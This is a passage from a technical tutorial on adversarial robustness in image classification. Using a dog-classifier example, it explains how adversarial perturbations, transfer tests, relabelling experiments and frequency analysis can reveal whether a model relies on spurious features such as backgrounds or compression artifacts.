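| Swapped backgrounds | Reliance on the lawn | A mask for each dog and a stock of backgrounds | The mask may cut off the dog, or the new scene may contain one |
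| Edits with a generative model | Reliance on lawns, collars, weather or anything else that a prompt can describe | A generative model and people to inspect its output | The edit may change the dog too |

**Frequency bands.** To confine a change to a band, the program applies a Fourier transform to δ, sets every frequency outside the band to zero and transforms the result back. The ℓ2 norm is convenient here because removing frequencies never increases it, but removing them can push single pixel values beyond an ℓ∞ limit. *Fourier Sensitivity and Regularization of Computer Vision Models* (Krishnamachari, Ng and Foo, 2023) offers a way to choose the band. The method takes the Fourier transform of the gradient with respect to the pixels, which shows the frequencies at which small changes affect the model most. These frequencies differed with the dataset, the training method and the network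 design. If changes in the highest band turn most dogs into "no dog" and equally large changes in lower bands do not, the model may plausibly be relying on the artifact. Fur also has high frequencies, so the result doesn't prove that it is.

**Recompression and resizing.** The adversary can save a photograph at each setting on a list and keep the version with the highest loss. With the 22 JPEG settings from *Invisible Shortcuts*, this takes 22 forward passes, about as much network computation as ten steps of PGD. These changes can be large in norm without altering the dog, but they are better at adding traces than at removing them. Saving a kitchen photograph as a JPEG adds compression traces, but resaving the spaniel photograph does not reliably remove its old ones. Blurring or shrinking the image weakens them, although in the augmentation experiments of *Invisible Shortcuts*, blur alone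 had little effect on a network's sensitivity to cameras.

**Swapping backgrounds** requires a segmentation mask, which marks the pixels that belong to the object. For a set of test images, *How Far Is Too Far?* (2026) turned each mask into a hard border between object and background, cut the object out and placed it on black, white or random noise. Training images would need the same editing in both classes. If only the dogs had cut edges or black surroundings, those would become new spurious features. The dog classifier needs spaniels on beaches labelled "dog" and also empty lawns labelled "no dog".

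An adversary can choose the background most likely to make a model misclassify an image. *Noise or Signal* (2020) reports that backgrounds chosen this way made standard models misclassify 87.5% of images as the class of the background, and that models could classify fairly well from backgrounds alone. The 87.5% is a worst case over many backgrounds, so it overstates how often a model would fail when an object appears against an unusual background. But small changes to the pixels could not have tested the models' dependence on backgrounds directly.

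**Generative edits.** A program can also edit an image by changing its latent vector, the list of numbers from which a generative model produces the image. Moving the vector in some directions changes one property, such as lighting or pose. *Algorithms for Adversarially Robust Deep Learning* (2025) describes earlier work that edits rotation or scale this way, and proposes robust training against a learned model of natural variation instead of a norm ball. For the dogs, such a model might turn lawns into snow and leave the animals in place.

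There is no standard measure of whether an edit changed only what it was meant to change. *Semantic Robustness Certification for Vision-Language Models* (2026) uses text prompts to define changes of colour, style, texture and background, so it relies partly on visual inspection to check them. In one example, a model's answer for a samosa changed to "gyoza" as the researchers made the samosa rounder, which is an error only if the edited image still shows a samosa.

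Generated images can also introduce their own traces. *Invisible Shortcuts* trained networks entirely on images generated by Stable Diffusion, all saved with the same high-quality JPEG setting. The networks still became about as sensitive to compression and resizing as networks trained on real photographs. The researchers suggest that the generator had reproduced traces that correlate with the content of its training images. An edit that replaces the lawn may therefore leave the artifact in place or add another, so the audit described earlier applies to edited images too.

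### When the budget can change the true class

*Fundamental Tradeoffs between Invariance and Sensitivity to Adversarial Perturbations* (Tramèr, Behrmann and colleagues, 2020) studies what happens when ε exceeds ε*. It distinguishes ordinary, sensitivity-based adversarial examples, in which only the model's prediction changes, from invariance-based ones, in which the true class changes and the prediction stays the same. For example, changing 20 pixels turns a handwritten 3 into a 5, but an overly invariant model still classifies it as a 3.

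No single budget prevents both failures if a harmless alteration can be larger under the norm than one that changes the class. Suppose the nearest image of another class lies at distance ε* from a photograph, and some harmless alteration of the photograph lies further away. A model trained with a budget up to ε* may still err on the harmless alteration, and one trained with a larger budget is trained to give the photograph's label to the image of the other class. A better measure of distance would help, but Tramèr and colleagues proved that a perfect one is as hard to construct as a perfect classifier. If every image of the same class were closer than every image of another class, a program could classify any image correctly by copying the label of its nearest neighbour.

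They tested this on MNIST, the standard dataset of handwritten digits. For each of 100 test digits, a program found a similar training digit of another class, allowed for small rotations and shifts, and moved the test digit towards it within the budget. Forty people then labelled the results. With an ℓ∞ budget of 0.4, which is 40% of the range from black to white, at least 70% of the labellers agreed on a new class for 37 of the 100 digits. When one of the researchers edited 50 digits by hand within the same budget, this happened for 88% of them.

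Adversarially trained networks did worse on such digits than an ordinary network did. Among the digits whose class had changed under a budget of 0.3, the ordinary network gave the new label for 33%, and a network adversarially trained with that budget gave it for none. These percentages are rough because the program had changed the class of only 21 of its 100 digits at this budget. But the researchers also trained a series of networks with budgets from 0 to 0.4, and the networks trained with larger budgets agreed with people less often.

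One network came with a mathematical proof that, for at least 87% of test digits, no change of up to 0.4 could alter its correct answer. The proof is valid, but it assumes the original label stays correct even when the change turns the digit into another one. On the hand-edited digits, the network agreed with people only 12% of the time.

Tramèr and colleagues explain with a small model how a network can do well in such training. Let z be the true class, either 1 or −1, and give each input two main features:

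$$x_1=\tfrac{z}{2},\qquad x_2=z\ \text{ in nearly all of the collected data}.$$

Only x₁ defines the class. Outside the dataset x₂ is almost unrelated to it, but the way people selected and cleaned the data has made the two agree. An adversary with an ℓ∞ budget of 0.99 can reverse the sign of x₁ by moving it from 0.5 to −0.49, but it can only move x₂ from 1 to 0.01, which leaves its sign unchanged. The adversarial loss therefore favours a model that ignores the core feature and uses the spurious one. The researchers found a feature of this kind in MNIST. The number of bright pixels should be a poor predictor of whether a digit is an 8, but in this dataset it predicts the 8s fairly well, and changes of 0.4 do not destroy it.

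The same could happen with the dogs. A budget large enough to hide a spaniel might still leave the lawn recognisably green. Training meant to remove one spurious heuristic would then strengthen another.

Photographs reach this point at much smaller budgets than MNIST digits. Tramèr and colleagues cite work in which a change of 16/255 made a cat look like a print on a shower curtain, and other work in which changes of 25/255 reliably misled people about CIFAR-10 images. *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Large Perturbations* (2020) nevertheless trained CIFAR-10 networks with 32/255. The loss did not fall when training started from scratch, but it did when training started from a network already trained at 8/255. This success is ambiguous because changes of 32/255 can turn one CIFAR-10 class into another. Mądry and colleagues note that an adversary that may change each pixel value by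 more than 0.5 can turn every photograph into the same grey rectangle.

Later work found the problem at the standard budget too. Bartoldson and colleagues attacked their best CIFAR-10 network with changes of up to 8/255, and it misclassified 2,629 of 10,000 test images. Three members of the team and the language model GPT-4 then tried to label these images. By the researchers' criterion, 727 no longer fitted their original label. Some showed nothing recognisable, and for 39% of the 727, the network and most of the human labellers chose the same wrong label. The share could differ with larger images or with more labellers from outside the team.

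A budget that keeps images consistent with their labels early in training may stop doing so as the network becomes more robust. An ordinary network makes mistakes after changes that mean nothing to people, so an adversary seldom needs to alter the object. Once training has removed those weaknesses, the adversary can succeed only by changing features that people use too. Bartoldson and colleagues report preliminary evidence that attacks during training also produce images that no longer fit their labels.

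Muthukumar, Pal and colleagues (2025), in *Disentangling Safe and Unsafe Corruptions via Anisotropy and Locality*, replace the norm with a measure that takes direction into account. They show a photograph of a rose hip under four alterations with the same ℓ∞ size, 240/255. Noise, motion blur and stronger colours leave it a rose hip, but the fourth alteration turns it into something else. Their measure is

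$$d(x,\delta)=\max_{u}\ \frac{\max(\langle\delta,u\rangle,0)}{g(x,u)}.$$

Each u is the direction from the photograph x to a training image of another class, ⟨δ, u⟩ is how far the alteration moves in that direction, and g is half the distance to that image. Noise and blur hardly move a photograph towards any particular image, so they count as small. On ImageNet, the measure separated most common corruptions from changes of class, which the ℓ∞ norm could not do.

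The measure has a drawback for finding spurious heuristics, because the training data determine which directions it treats as dangerous. If the dogs in that data stand on lawns, the direction from "dog" to "no dog" includes removing the lawn. The adversary would then have little freedom to remove the lawn, which is the change needed to expose the heuristic. Muthukumar and colleagues allow the calculation to include segmentation masks, and a mask that discounted the background could correct this, but only if someone already suspected the background.

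Another remedy is to train on images whose class has changed, using their new labels. *On the Effect of Adversarial Training Against Invariance-based Adversarial Examples* (2023) found that this works better when the network trains on both kinds of adversarial example at the same time than on one kind after the other. The labels an earlier algorithm had assigned to such images were unreliable, so the researchers used human labels. Human labeling is also a useful check on any perturbation set. Before training, and again when the model has become more robust, people who have not seen the originals should label a sample of the adversary's images. If they often fail to see a dog where the label is "dog", the budget is too large or the set contains the wrong kind of change.

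## Telling a learned feature from a defect of one model

There are two possible reasons why a model misclassifies an altered photograph that people agree still shows a dog. The model may have learned a pattern that predicts "dog" throughout the training data, and the adversary has disturbed that pattern. Or the decision boundary may pass very close to this photograph because of an accident of training, such as the random starting values or a few wrong labels. Such an accident is a defect of one model and is not evidence of a correlation in the dataset.

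Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues showed in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features* (2019) that standard attacks exploit learned patterns. Nakkiran replied that defects are common too, and that a slightly different attack finds them. Together, their experiments provide a way to check whether an adversary's examples exploit a learned feature or a defect of one model.

### Useful, robust and non-robust features

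Ilyas and colleagues define a feature as a function f that gives each image a number, such as how furry it looks. They shift and scale these numbers so that the average is 0 and the variance is 1. With two classes, let y be 1 for "dog" and −1 for "no dog". A feature is ρ-useful, for some ρ above 0, if

$$\mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim\mathcal{D}}\big[y\,f(x)\big]\ \ge\ \rho,$$

which means that f tends to be positive on dogs and negative on everything else. It is γ-robustly useful, for some γ above 0, if this still holds after the worst permitted alteration:

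$$\mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim\mathcal{D}}\Big[\inf_{\delta\in\mathcal{S}} y\,f(x+\delta)\Big]\ \ge\ \gamma.$$

The infimum, inf, is the lowest value the adversary can reach within the perturbation set 𝒮. A useful, non-robust feature is ρ-useful for some ρ clearly above 0 but not γ-robustly useful for any γ ≥ 0.

Suppose half of the photographs show dogs, and a feature is 1 when the compression artifact is present and −1 when it is absent. If the artifact matches the label in 98% of each class, the average of y f(x) is 0.98 − 0.02 = 0.96. An adversary that can always add or remove the artifact lowers this average to −1, so the feature is useful but non-robust. If a feature for the dog's shape also averages 0.96, but the adversary can lower that by only 0.1, the average is still 0.86 and the feature is robustly useful.

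### Training on images that look mislabelled

The main experiment tests whether adversarial perturbations contain patterns that predict labels on ordinary images. On CIFAR-10, it works as follows:

1. Train an ordinary classifier.
2. Choose a wrong target class for each training image. In one version the choice is random. In the other it follows a fixed rule, so that every cat becomes a "deer", every deer a "dog" and every dog a "frog".
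3. Use a targeted attack to alter each image slightly until the classifier gives the target class. The budget was 0.5 in the ℓ2 norm, enough to shift every pixel value by about two of the 255 brightness steps.
4. Replace each label with the target class.
5. Train a new classifier from scratch on the result, and test it on ordinary, unaltered images with their correct labels.

To a person, the new training set looks like the old one with wrong labels. Ilyas and colleagues ran the experiment on CIFAR-10 and Restricted ImageNet, a version of ImageNet with far fewer classes.

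| Training images | Accuracy on ordinary CIFAR-10 test images | Accuracy on ordinary Restricted ImageNet test images |
|---|---|---|
| Unaltered, correct labels | 95.3% | 96.6% |
| Altered towards a random class and relabelled | 63.3% | 87.9% |
| Altered towards a fixed class and relabelled | 43.7% | 64.4% |

Random guessing would be right 10% of the time on CIFAR-10. A classifier that learned from the visible objects under the fixed rule would do even worse, because every dog it saw in training would have been labelled "frog", and it would answer "frog" to nearly every dog. The new classifier was right 43.7% of the time, so it must have learned from the perturbations, the only other link between the images and their new labels. The perturbations must contain patterns that people can't see but that also occur in ordinary photographs and predict the correct class there. If the attack had exploited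 only defects of the original classifier, the new one would have learned patterns that are absent from ordinary images or don't predict the class in them.

A simpler version uses the dog classifier. An adversary removes the artifact from every dog photograph and adds it to every other photograph, and the researchers swap the labels. Every training label is then wrong, but the artifact still appears with the label "dog". A new classifier that learns the artifact will do well on held-out photographs from the original collection, where the dogs have it.

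Goh (2019) raised a problem with the random version in *Robust Feature Leakage*. Suppose a robust feature is 1 on cats and −1 on dogs, and the adversary can change it by 0.1. Random relabelling makes its average 0 under both labels. The attack then raises it by 0.1 on images relabelled "cat" and lowers it by 0.1 on images relabelled "dog". A new classifier can learn from this small difference to associate higher values with cats, without using any non-robust feature. The fixed rule prevents this. If it swaps the two labels, cats labelled "dog" still have a value of 0.9 after the attack and dogs labelled "cat" a value of −0.9, so a classifier that relied on this feature would confuse cats and dogs in ordinary images.

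To measure the leakage, Goh trained a linear classifier on only ten features taken from a robust linear classifier. It reached 23.5% accuracy on the CIFAR-10 test images with random relabelling and 6.81% with the fixed rule, which is below chance. So robust features explain part of the result with random relabelling, possibly more than Goh measured, since a nonlinear classifier might pick up further leakage. Goh compares the 23.5% with a total of 88%, but that appears to be the figure for Restricted ImageNet. The CIFAR-10 total was 63.3%, so the leaked share is larger than the comparison suggests. The result with the fixed rule is much better evidence for non-robust features than the result with random relabelling.

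Later experiments reproduced the effect. Crawford, Khanna and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial Samples Are Not Created Equal*, obtained 62.0% on CIFAR-10 with random targets and 33.4% with the fixed rule. Mouton, Rabe and colleagues (2026), in *Useful nonrobust features are ubiquitous in biomedical images*, used random targets on five sets of medical images. Their new networks did better than guessing on all five. They scored 59.24% on one set of tissue images, where guessing would give 11%, and 81.62% on a pneumonia task, where guessing would give 50%. Because the targets were random, leakage could account for some of the improvement over guessing.

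### Removing the fragile features from a dataset

Ilyas and colleagues also tried the reverse, a "robustified" dataset that keeps mainly the features an adversarially trained network uses. For each training image x, they started from another image chosen without regard to its label, and changed the pixels until the network represented it almost the same way as x:

$$\min_{x_r}\ \lVert g(x_r)-g(x)\rVert_2.$$

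Here g(x) is the network's activations in the last layer before the class scores. The image x_r gets the label of x. Features that the network ignores should keep their values from the starting image, which are unrelated to the label. As a control, the researchers built a second dataset the same way, using an ordinary network.

Standard training on the robustified images produced a network with some resistance to attack, although no adversary took part in that training. The control dataset gave good accuracy but almost no resistance. Crawford and colleagues repeated both on CIFAR-10, with these accuracies:

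| Training | Unaltered images | Attack of 3/255 | Attack of 8/255 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard, original images | 94.1% | 3.7% | 0.7% |
| Adversarial, original images | 87.8% | 83.2% | 61.6% |
| Standard, robustified images | 84.5% | 42.2% | 2.0% |
| Standard, control images | 81.5% | 3.4% | 2.0% |

The 42.2% result shows that the content of a dataset influences how fragile a network becomes. But the resistance disappears at 8/255, so the method is no substitute for adversarial training. Crawford and colleagues found that most successful attacks of 8/255 on the network trained on robustified images exploited learned features rather than defects that adversarial training would have repaired. They think that robust features contain useful non-robust ones, so a network trained in the standard way on robustified images can learn fragile features again.

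### Perturbations that fool only one model

Nakkiran's counter-case uses the same kind of network and the same dataset. He trained a ResNet18, a smaller relative of ResNet-50, as the target f, and ten more copies f₁ to f₁₀ from different random starting values. The attack then looks for an altered image that minimises

$$L(f,x+\delta,t)+\frac{1}{10}\sum_{i=1}^{10}L(f_i,x+\delta,y),$$

where t is the wrong target class and y the correct one. The first term pushes f towards the wrong answer, and the sum keeps the ten copies at the right one. A pattern that really predicts class t would tend to move all the networks towards t, so the attack avoids such patterns and uses whatever is peculiar to f.

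Nakkiran then tested the altered images on a newly trained ResNet18 that he had not used in the search, and counted how often it gave the same wrong class. He also repeated the relabelling experiment with the fixed rule.

| Attack | Fools the target | Transfers to a fresh network | New classifier's accuracy on ordinary images |
|---|---|---|---|
| Projected gradient descent, ℓ∞ | 99.6% | 52.1% | 23.7% |
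| Nakkiran's attack, ℓ∞ | 98.6% | 0.8% | 2.5% |
| Projected gradient descent, ℓ2 | 99.9% | 82.5% | 33.2% |
| Nakkiran's attack, ℓ2 | 99.3% | 1.7% | 2.8% |

Accuracies of 2.5% and 2.8% are well below guessing because the new classifier learned from the visible objects and labeled dogs "frog", as in its training set. It learned nothing useful about ordinary images from the perturbations. Crawford and colleagues found the same, with accuracies of 7.8% under the fixed rule and 11.3% with random targets.

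Nakkiran's second example is a dataset with no fragile features. Every image is entirely black or entirely white, with pixel values of −1 or 1 plus random noise of up to 0.1, and 10% of the labels are wrong. A simple rule that compares the overall brightness with 0 withstands any change of up to 0.9 per pixel. Nakkiran trained a ResNet18 on 10,000 such images until it fitted 99.9% of the labels, including the wrong ones. A change of 0.01 per pixel then reversed its answer on almost every test image. The network was still robust after one pass through the data, and became fragile only as it adjusted its decision boundary to fit the mislabelled images. This fragility appears only when the dataset has both the pixel noise and the wrong labels.

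He also objects to the definition of non-robust features. For any robust feature, one can invent another with the same value on every real image but which changes abruptly on altered ones. Every dataset therefore has non-robust features by this definition, and we learn nothing about a dataset from the fact that it has them. The objection is correct, but the relabelling experiment doesn't depend on the definition. An attack on such an invented feature would add a pattern that never occurs in real images, and a classifier trained on that pattern would fail the ordinary test.

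In their reply, Engstrom and colleagues accept that adversarial examples can come from defects. They say they meant only that useful non-robust features exist and cause some of the vulnerability, so repairing defects will not remove all of it. They also think Nakkiran's result supports a link between transfer and learned features. Ilyas and colleagues had trained five network designs on the relabelled images, and the original attacks transferred most often to the designs that learned most from those images. Nakkiran's perturbations fit the same trend, since they do not transfer and networks do not learn from them.

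Engstrom and colleagues report in their reply that networks trained under the fixed rule follow the non-robust features more than the visible objects, but this preference depends on the attack. It holds in Nakkiran's ℓ2 experiment, where the new classifier gave the correct label to 33.2% of test images and the shifted label, such as "frog" for a dog, to 27.3%. The order is reversed in the ℓ∞ experiment, with 23.7% correct and 40.4% shifted, although 23.7% is still far more than a classifier using only the visible objects could achieve.

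### How often each cause occurs

Crawford and colleagues turned transfer into a measurement for single images. They trained four more copies of the attacked network from different starting values and averaged their outputs, written f̃. For an image x of class y, altered to x′ with target t, the measure is

$$JS_\Delta=\frac{JS\big(\tilde f(x),\tilde f(x')\big)}{d_{y,t}}.$$

JS is the Jensen–Shannon distance, which measures how much two sets of class probabilities differ, and d is the average distance between the outputs for ordinary images of classes y and t. A value near 1 means the alteration changed the copies' outputs as much as replacing a dog with a real frog would. A value near 0 means the outputs barely changed, so the attack exploited a defect of the one network.

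On CIFAR-10 with ordinary networks, 39.6% of successful attacks with a budget of 3/255 scored below 0.1. The share fell to 14.5% at 5/255 and 0.2% at 8/255. Exploiting a defect seems to take less change than altering a learned feature, so a very small budget yields proportionally more defects. Adversarial training raises the budgets at which defects are common. On an adversarially trained network, 36.6% of successful attacks scored below 0.1 at 8/255, and 3.5% did at 32/255. A budget that mostly revealed learned features before retraining may therefore reveal many more defects afterwards.

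Defects were also sensitive to harmless changes to the image. After the random flips, crops, rotations and colour changes used in training, ordinary attacks of size 16/255 kept their target class in 95.1% of cases. Attacks of the same size designed not to transfer kept it in only 3.9%, and 85.7% of the images in this second group went back to the correct class. Applying these changes is therefore a quick test that needs no extra networks, but it only works for a model trained with them.

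A training method can reduce defects without removing learned features. Sharpness-aware minimisation applies small worst-case changes to the model's parameters during training, rather than to the images. In the same study, it greatly reduced the share of defects among successful attacks. But the average ℓ∞ change needed to alter a learned feature stayed at 0.013, whereas adversarial training raised it to 0.051. A network trained with sharpness-aware minimisation may therefore still rely on an artifact even if it has fewer adversarial examples.

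Crawford and colleagues warn that features and defects probably lie on a continuum, and that the measure suits networks whose separately trained copies learn similar decision boundaries. If one training run learns the artifact and another does not, a learned feature can look like a defect.

### Non-robust and spurious features

A non-robust feature need not be spurious, and a spurious feature need not be non-robust, as four features of the dog photographs show.

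| Feature | Part of the concept? | Can small pixel changes reverse it? | In photographs from another source |
|---|---|---|---|
| The dog's shape | Yes | No | Still predicts "dog" |
| The fine texture of its fur | Yes | Often | Still predicts "dog" if the images are sharp |
| The compression artifact | No | Yes | Fails if the files had different processing |
| The lawn | No | No | Fails if the dogs are indoors |

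The relabelling experiment shows that a pattern predicts labels on new images from the same source, as both the artifact and the fur do. *Adversarial Examples and the Deeper Riddle of Induction* (2020), a philosophical paper, considers whether such features are real aspects of the world that people miss because their eyesight is less sharp. If some are, removing them discards real information.

Mouton and colleagues found that adversarial training reduced accuracy on one set of medical tissue images from 88.55% to 76.08%, but raised it from 24.89% to 45.78% on test images with added noise, blur, compression and similar damage. The fragile features were evidently useful on clean images but unreliable on damaged ones. That doesn't show they are spurious, because blur destroys a real sign of disease in fine tissue as readily as an artifact. Images from another hospital would be a better test,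 and the researchers suggest using independently sourced data.

A feature that helps on average can also mislead on particular images. *Natural Jammers* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) compared an ordinary ResNet-50 with an adversarially trained one on 50,000 unaltered ImageNet photographs. Only the ordinary network classified 5,002 of them correctly, and only the adversarially trained one classified another 2,140 correctly. When high frequencies were removed from those 2,140 photographs, the ordinary network classified 31.8% of them correctly, so fine patterns seem to have caused some of its errors. However, any two networks disagree on some images, and because the ordinary network had misclassified all 2,140 photographs, changing them could only improve its score.

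The misclassified photographs varied greatly by model. The sets for different network designs typically shared less than 15% of their combined images. Even cropping 2% from the edges removed 738 of the 2,140 photographs from the set and added 873 others. A handful of photographs that one network misclassifies is therefore a poor guide to what networks learn from the dataset, and a check should use many photographs.

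Li, Wang and colleagues (2023), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Real Features*, accept that non-robust features are useful in ordinary training with labels, but dispute that they are useful in other kinds of training. They made datasets containing mainly robust or mainly non-robust features. They then trained networks on each dataset with labels and with three self-supervised methods, in which the network learns from the images alone by matching altered copies of an image, filling in hidden parts or removing noise. They used a linear classifier to predict the labels from each network's representations, divided its accuracy by the accuracy after training on natural images, and took the lowest ratio over the four methods. On CIFAR-10 this was 0.791 for robust features and 0.307 for non-robust ones.

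They conclude that non-robust features are shortcuts for one kind of training. This is a reasonable objection to calling these features useful in general, but it matters less for finding spurious heuristics. A compression artifact may be useful only for predicting labels, but a classifier trained with labels will still rely on it.

### Superposition as another explanation

Some researchers look for the cause of adversarial examples in how networks store information. A layer represents each image as a list of n numbers, and a feature corresponds to a direction in that n-dimensional space. At most n directions can be at right angles to one another, but a network can represent more than n features if their directions overlap slightly, which is called superposition. The overlaps usually cause little interference because few features are active in any one image.

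An adversary can activate many overlapping features together. Suppose 100 features each overlap with the "dog" direction by 0.1. Activating each by 0.1 adds 100 × 0.1 × 0.1 = 1 to the network's reading for "dog", even though each feature has changed only slightly and may have nothing to do with dogs.

Gorton and Lewis (2025), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition*, tested this on small networks that compress 100 features into 20 numbers and reconstruct them. When they made the features rarer, the networks used more superposition and generally became easier to attack. Adversarial training reduced both superposition and vulnerability. They could not vary superposition directly in a ResNet18 trained on ImageNet, so they used sparse autoencoders, which reconstruct a layer's output from a few features at a time. These worked better on adversarially trained networks, which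 is indirect evidence that those networks have less superposition. Gorton and Lewis think superposition may be the main cause of adversarial examples, but accept that they cannot measure its share in real networks.

In *Adversarial Vulnerability from Interference Between Features in Superposition*, Stevinson, Prieto and colleagues (2025) make the more limited claim that superposition is sufficient for adversarial examples but not necessary. They trained small networks to identify which of several classes had the most evidence in the input. When the middle layer had as many dimensions as there were classes, all 1,000 attempted attacks failed. With fewer dimensions, attacks succeeded, and whether they transferred depended on correlations in the data. Between networks with different starting values, 5% of attacks transferred when the inputs were independent, and 98% transferred when strong correlations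 forced the networks to arrange their features in the same way.

They found signs of the same mechanism in image classifiers. They used the overlaps between classes in the final layer to predict how an attack would affect the scores of classes other than the original and the target. On CIFAR-10, the correlation between predicted and actual effects was 0.89 when they limited that layer to two dimensions, but only 0.16 with ten, one for each class. Interference may therefore explain less in networks with enough dimensions to keep features separate, though strong regularisation, which favours simpler networks, restored the effect without a narrow layer.

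This makes transfer harder to interpret. The correlations in the small networks were between inputs, and none had to link an input to the wrong label. An attack could transfer between two dog classifiers because both store "lawn", "collar" and "fur" in similar overlapping directions, even if no single pattern in the perturbation predicts "dog". Gorton and Lewis suggest that superposition could also explain the relabelling result, because the perturbations activate combinations of useful features, but they did not test this.

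The explanations are compatible. *Why Does Robustness Reduce Superposition?* (2026) reports that adversarially trained networks drop non-robust features, and proposes that this happens because the features raise the adversarial loss and interfere with others. Superposition then falls because fewer features remain to share the space.

### Checking the examples an adversary finds

For the dog classifier, the check has three steps.

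1. Train several new models on the same data with the same method but different starting values. Begin from scratch where possible. *What Makes Adversarial Examples Transfer Across Deepfake Detectors?* (2026) found a strong association between transfer and shared pretraining, so two models adapted from the same pretrained network may share a weakness that the dog photographs did not cause.

2. Attack the original model on many images and try the results on the new models. Record the change in their outputs as well as the number of wrong answers, since an alteration can push a new model towards "dog" without taking it across the boundary. Random noise of the same size provides a baseline.

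3. Alter the whole training set towards wrong classes by a fixed rule, relabel it, train a new model and test it on ordinary held-out images. A single adversarial example can't train a model, so this step judges what an attack generally exploits.

| Do the examples transfer? | Does a new model learn from them? | Conclusion |
|---|---|---|
| Yes | Yes | The attack exploits patterns that predict labels in this dataset. They may be core or spurious. |
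| Yes | No | The models share a weakness, perhaps from their design, pretraining or feature geometry. There is no good evidence yet of a predictive pattern. |
| No | Yes | The data contain a predictive pattern, but the models tested may not all use it. Try more models, and check for leakage if the targets were random. |
| No | No | The attack probably exploits defects of the original model. |

The new models should be trained by the same method as the original. Li and colleagues found that attacks transferred well between network designs trained with labels but poorly between training methods, even for the same design. A failure to transfer to a self-supervised model is therefore weak evidence about what the original learned from its labels. However, *Shared Vulnerabilities in Robustness-Optimized Defenses* (2026) found that attacks transferred better among adversarially trained classifiers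 than among ordinary ones, even across designs. It attributed this to the training, which can make different models sensitive in the same regions of an image. Transfer between two retrained dog classifiers is therefore weaker evidence of a surviving artifact than it first appears.

The dataset may still contain a spurious correlation even if the adversarial examples don't transfer to other models and a new model learns nothing useful from them. Nakkiran's attack found defects, while projected gradient descent found learned features, in networks with the same design and training data. Researchers should therefore repeat the check with an ordinary attack, such as projected gradient descent, and a somewhat larger budget before ruling out a spurious correlation, as long as people can still recognise the dogs in the images.

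## Naming the heuristic and confirming it

The transfer and relabelling checks can show that an attack exploits a pattern that predicts "dog" in the dataset, but not which pattern. To identify it, the researchers need a hypothesis specific enough to be proven wrong, such as "the classifier answers *dog* when a photograph contains traces of this preprocessing step". They then need to test it by changing only those traces in a photograph.

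### Comparing perturbations across many images

A single perturbation is hard to interpret because it mixes the model's response to the artifact with its response to everything else in the image. Averaging perturbations over many images helps if the artifact is always at the same pixel positions. The artifact's share of the perturbation then stays the same, while the rest varies between images and shrinks in the average, roughly in proportion to one over the square root of the number of images. Images where the adversary added the artifact need to be averaged separately from those where it removed the artifact, because the two effects would otherwise cancel.

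Cropping and resizing shift the pattern, and then even this average may come out blank. The average spectrum avoids the problem:

$$S(k)=\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\big|\mathcal{F}(\delta_i)_k\big|.$$

Here δᵢ is the perturbation of image i, ℱ is the Fourier transform and k is a frequency. The absolute value discards position, so shifted copies of one pattern add up.

However, a peak at high frequencies is not enough to identify the heuristic. *A Fourier Perspective on Model Robustness in Computer Vision* (Yin, Gontijo Lopes and colleagues, 2019) found that perturbations against standard models had more high-frequency content than those against adversarially trained ones. *A Frequency Perspective of Adversarial Robustness* (Maiya, Ehrlich and colleagues, 2021) found the same pattern on CIFAR-10, but on ImageNet, perturbations acted mainly through low and middle frequencies even against standard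 models. *A Spectral Perspective towards Understanding and Improving Adversarial Robustness* (2023) concludes that the spectrum depends on both the dataset and the model's own frequency bias. The dog classifier should therefore be compared with a control network of the same design, trained on photographs that all went through the same preprocessing. A peak that appears only for the original classifier is worth following up.

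Two other methods measure sensitivity at each frequency. Maiya and colleagues restricted the attack to one frequency at a time and recorded the remaining accuracy, which is low where the margin is short. Yin and colleagues added noise of a fixed ℓ2 size at one frequency at a time, a method that needs no gradients. Their standard CIFAR-10 model was highly sensitive to all but the lowest frequencies, so the control matters here too.

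An ℓ2 budget suits this work better than an ℓ∞ budget. The ℓ∞ attack keeps only the sign of the gradient, so it changes an unimportant pixel as much as an important one. Maiya and colleagues also point out that taking the sign turns some low-frequency information into high-frequency information.

The location of the changes also helps identify the heuristic. Changes concentrated in one corner suggest a watermark, changes around the dog suggest the background, and changes spread evenly over the image suggest something that affects the whole file, such as compression. JPEG works in blocks of 8 by 8 pixels, so researchers who suspect compression can average the changes at each of the 64 positions across all blocks. A regular pattern in those averages would support the suspicion.

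One heuristic may explain only some of the failures, so researchers can group the perturbations by spectrum and location and compare the groups with the file records from the audit. If most of the perturbations in a group come from photographs that went through the same resizing program, that program is a candidate source of the heuristic. The hypothesis should state the feature, the direction of its effect and the images it applies to, for example "adding this program's traces changes the prediction from *no dog* to *dog* in photographs without dogs".

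### Why some perturbations look like noise

A linear model shows where the noise comes from. If the score for "dog" is w·x, where w is a list of weights, one for each pixel value, the ℓ2 alteration of size ε that raises the score most is

$$\delta=\varepsilon\,\frac{w}{\lVert w\rVert_2}.$$

In a linear model, the perturbation shows the weights w. In a deep network, the gradient replaces w and changes from image to image, but the perturbation still shows what the model responds to. Standard training puts weight on any pattern that helps predict the label, whether or not people can see it. Yin and colleagues trained and tested ImageNet models on images that kept only high frequencies, and the models reached 50% accuracy using features that people can hardly see. A perturbation made of many such features looks like noise to a person even when it carries a lot of information about the class.

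An adversarially trained model keeps mostly features that only a large change to the image can alter, such as shapes, colours and coarse textures. Raising or lowering one of the model's outputs by editing the image therefore requires changing those features, and people can recognise the result. This makes adversarially trained models useful for investigating heuristics, even for researchers who intend to deploy a standard model.

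### Adversarially trained models as instruments

Singla and Feizi (2021), in *Salient ImageNet*, started with a ResNet-50 adversarially trained with an ℓ2 budget of 3. For each class, they took the 2,048 neurons in the last layer before the class scores, multiplied each neuron's average activation by its weight in the class score, and kept the five neurons with the largest products. Crowdworkers on Mechanical Turk then judged whether each neuron responded to the main object, a separate object or the background. The workers saw the five images that activated the neuron most, heatmaps of the regions responsible, and copies of the images altered to activate it further. The altered copies help when a heatmap is ambiguous. One heatmap covered both a cougar and some wires, and the altered image made clear that the neuron responded to the wires.

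To test whether these features matter to standard models, the researchers added noise to the regions the neurons had marked. Without noise, a standard ResNet-50 recognised 95.4% of drakes. Noise on any spurious region, such as the water, lowered this by at least 41.5 points, while noise on a core region, such as the bird's head, lowered it by at most 4.6. The amount of noise varied with the region, so they repeated the comparison with noise of similar average ℓ2 size and found similar trends.

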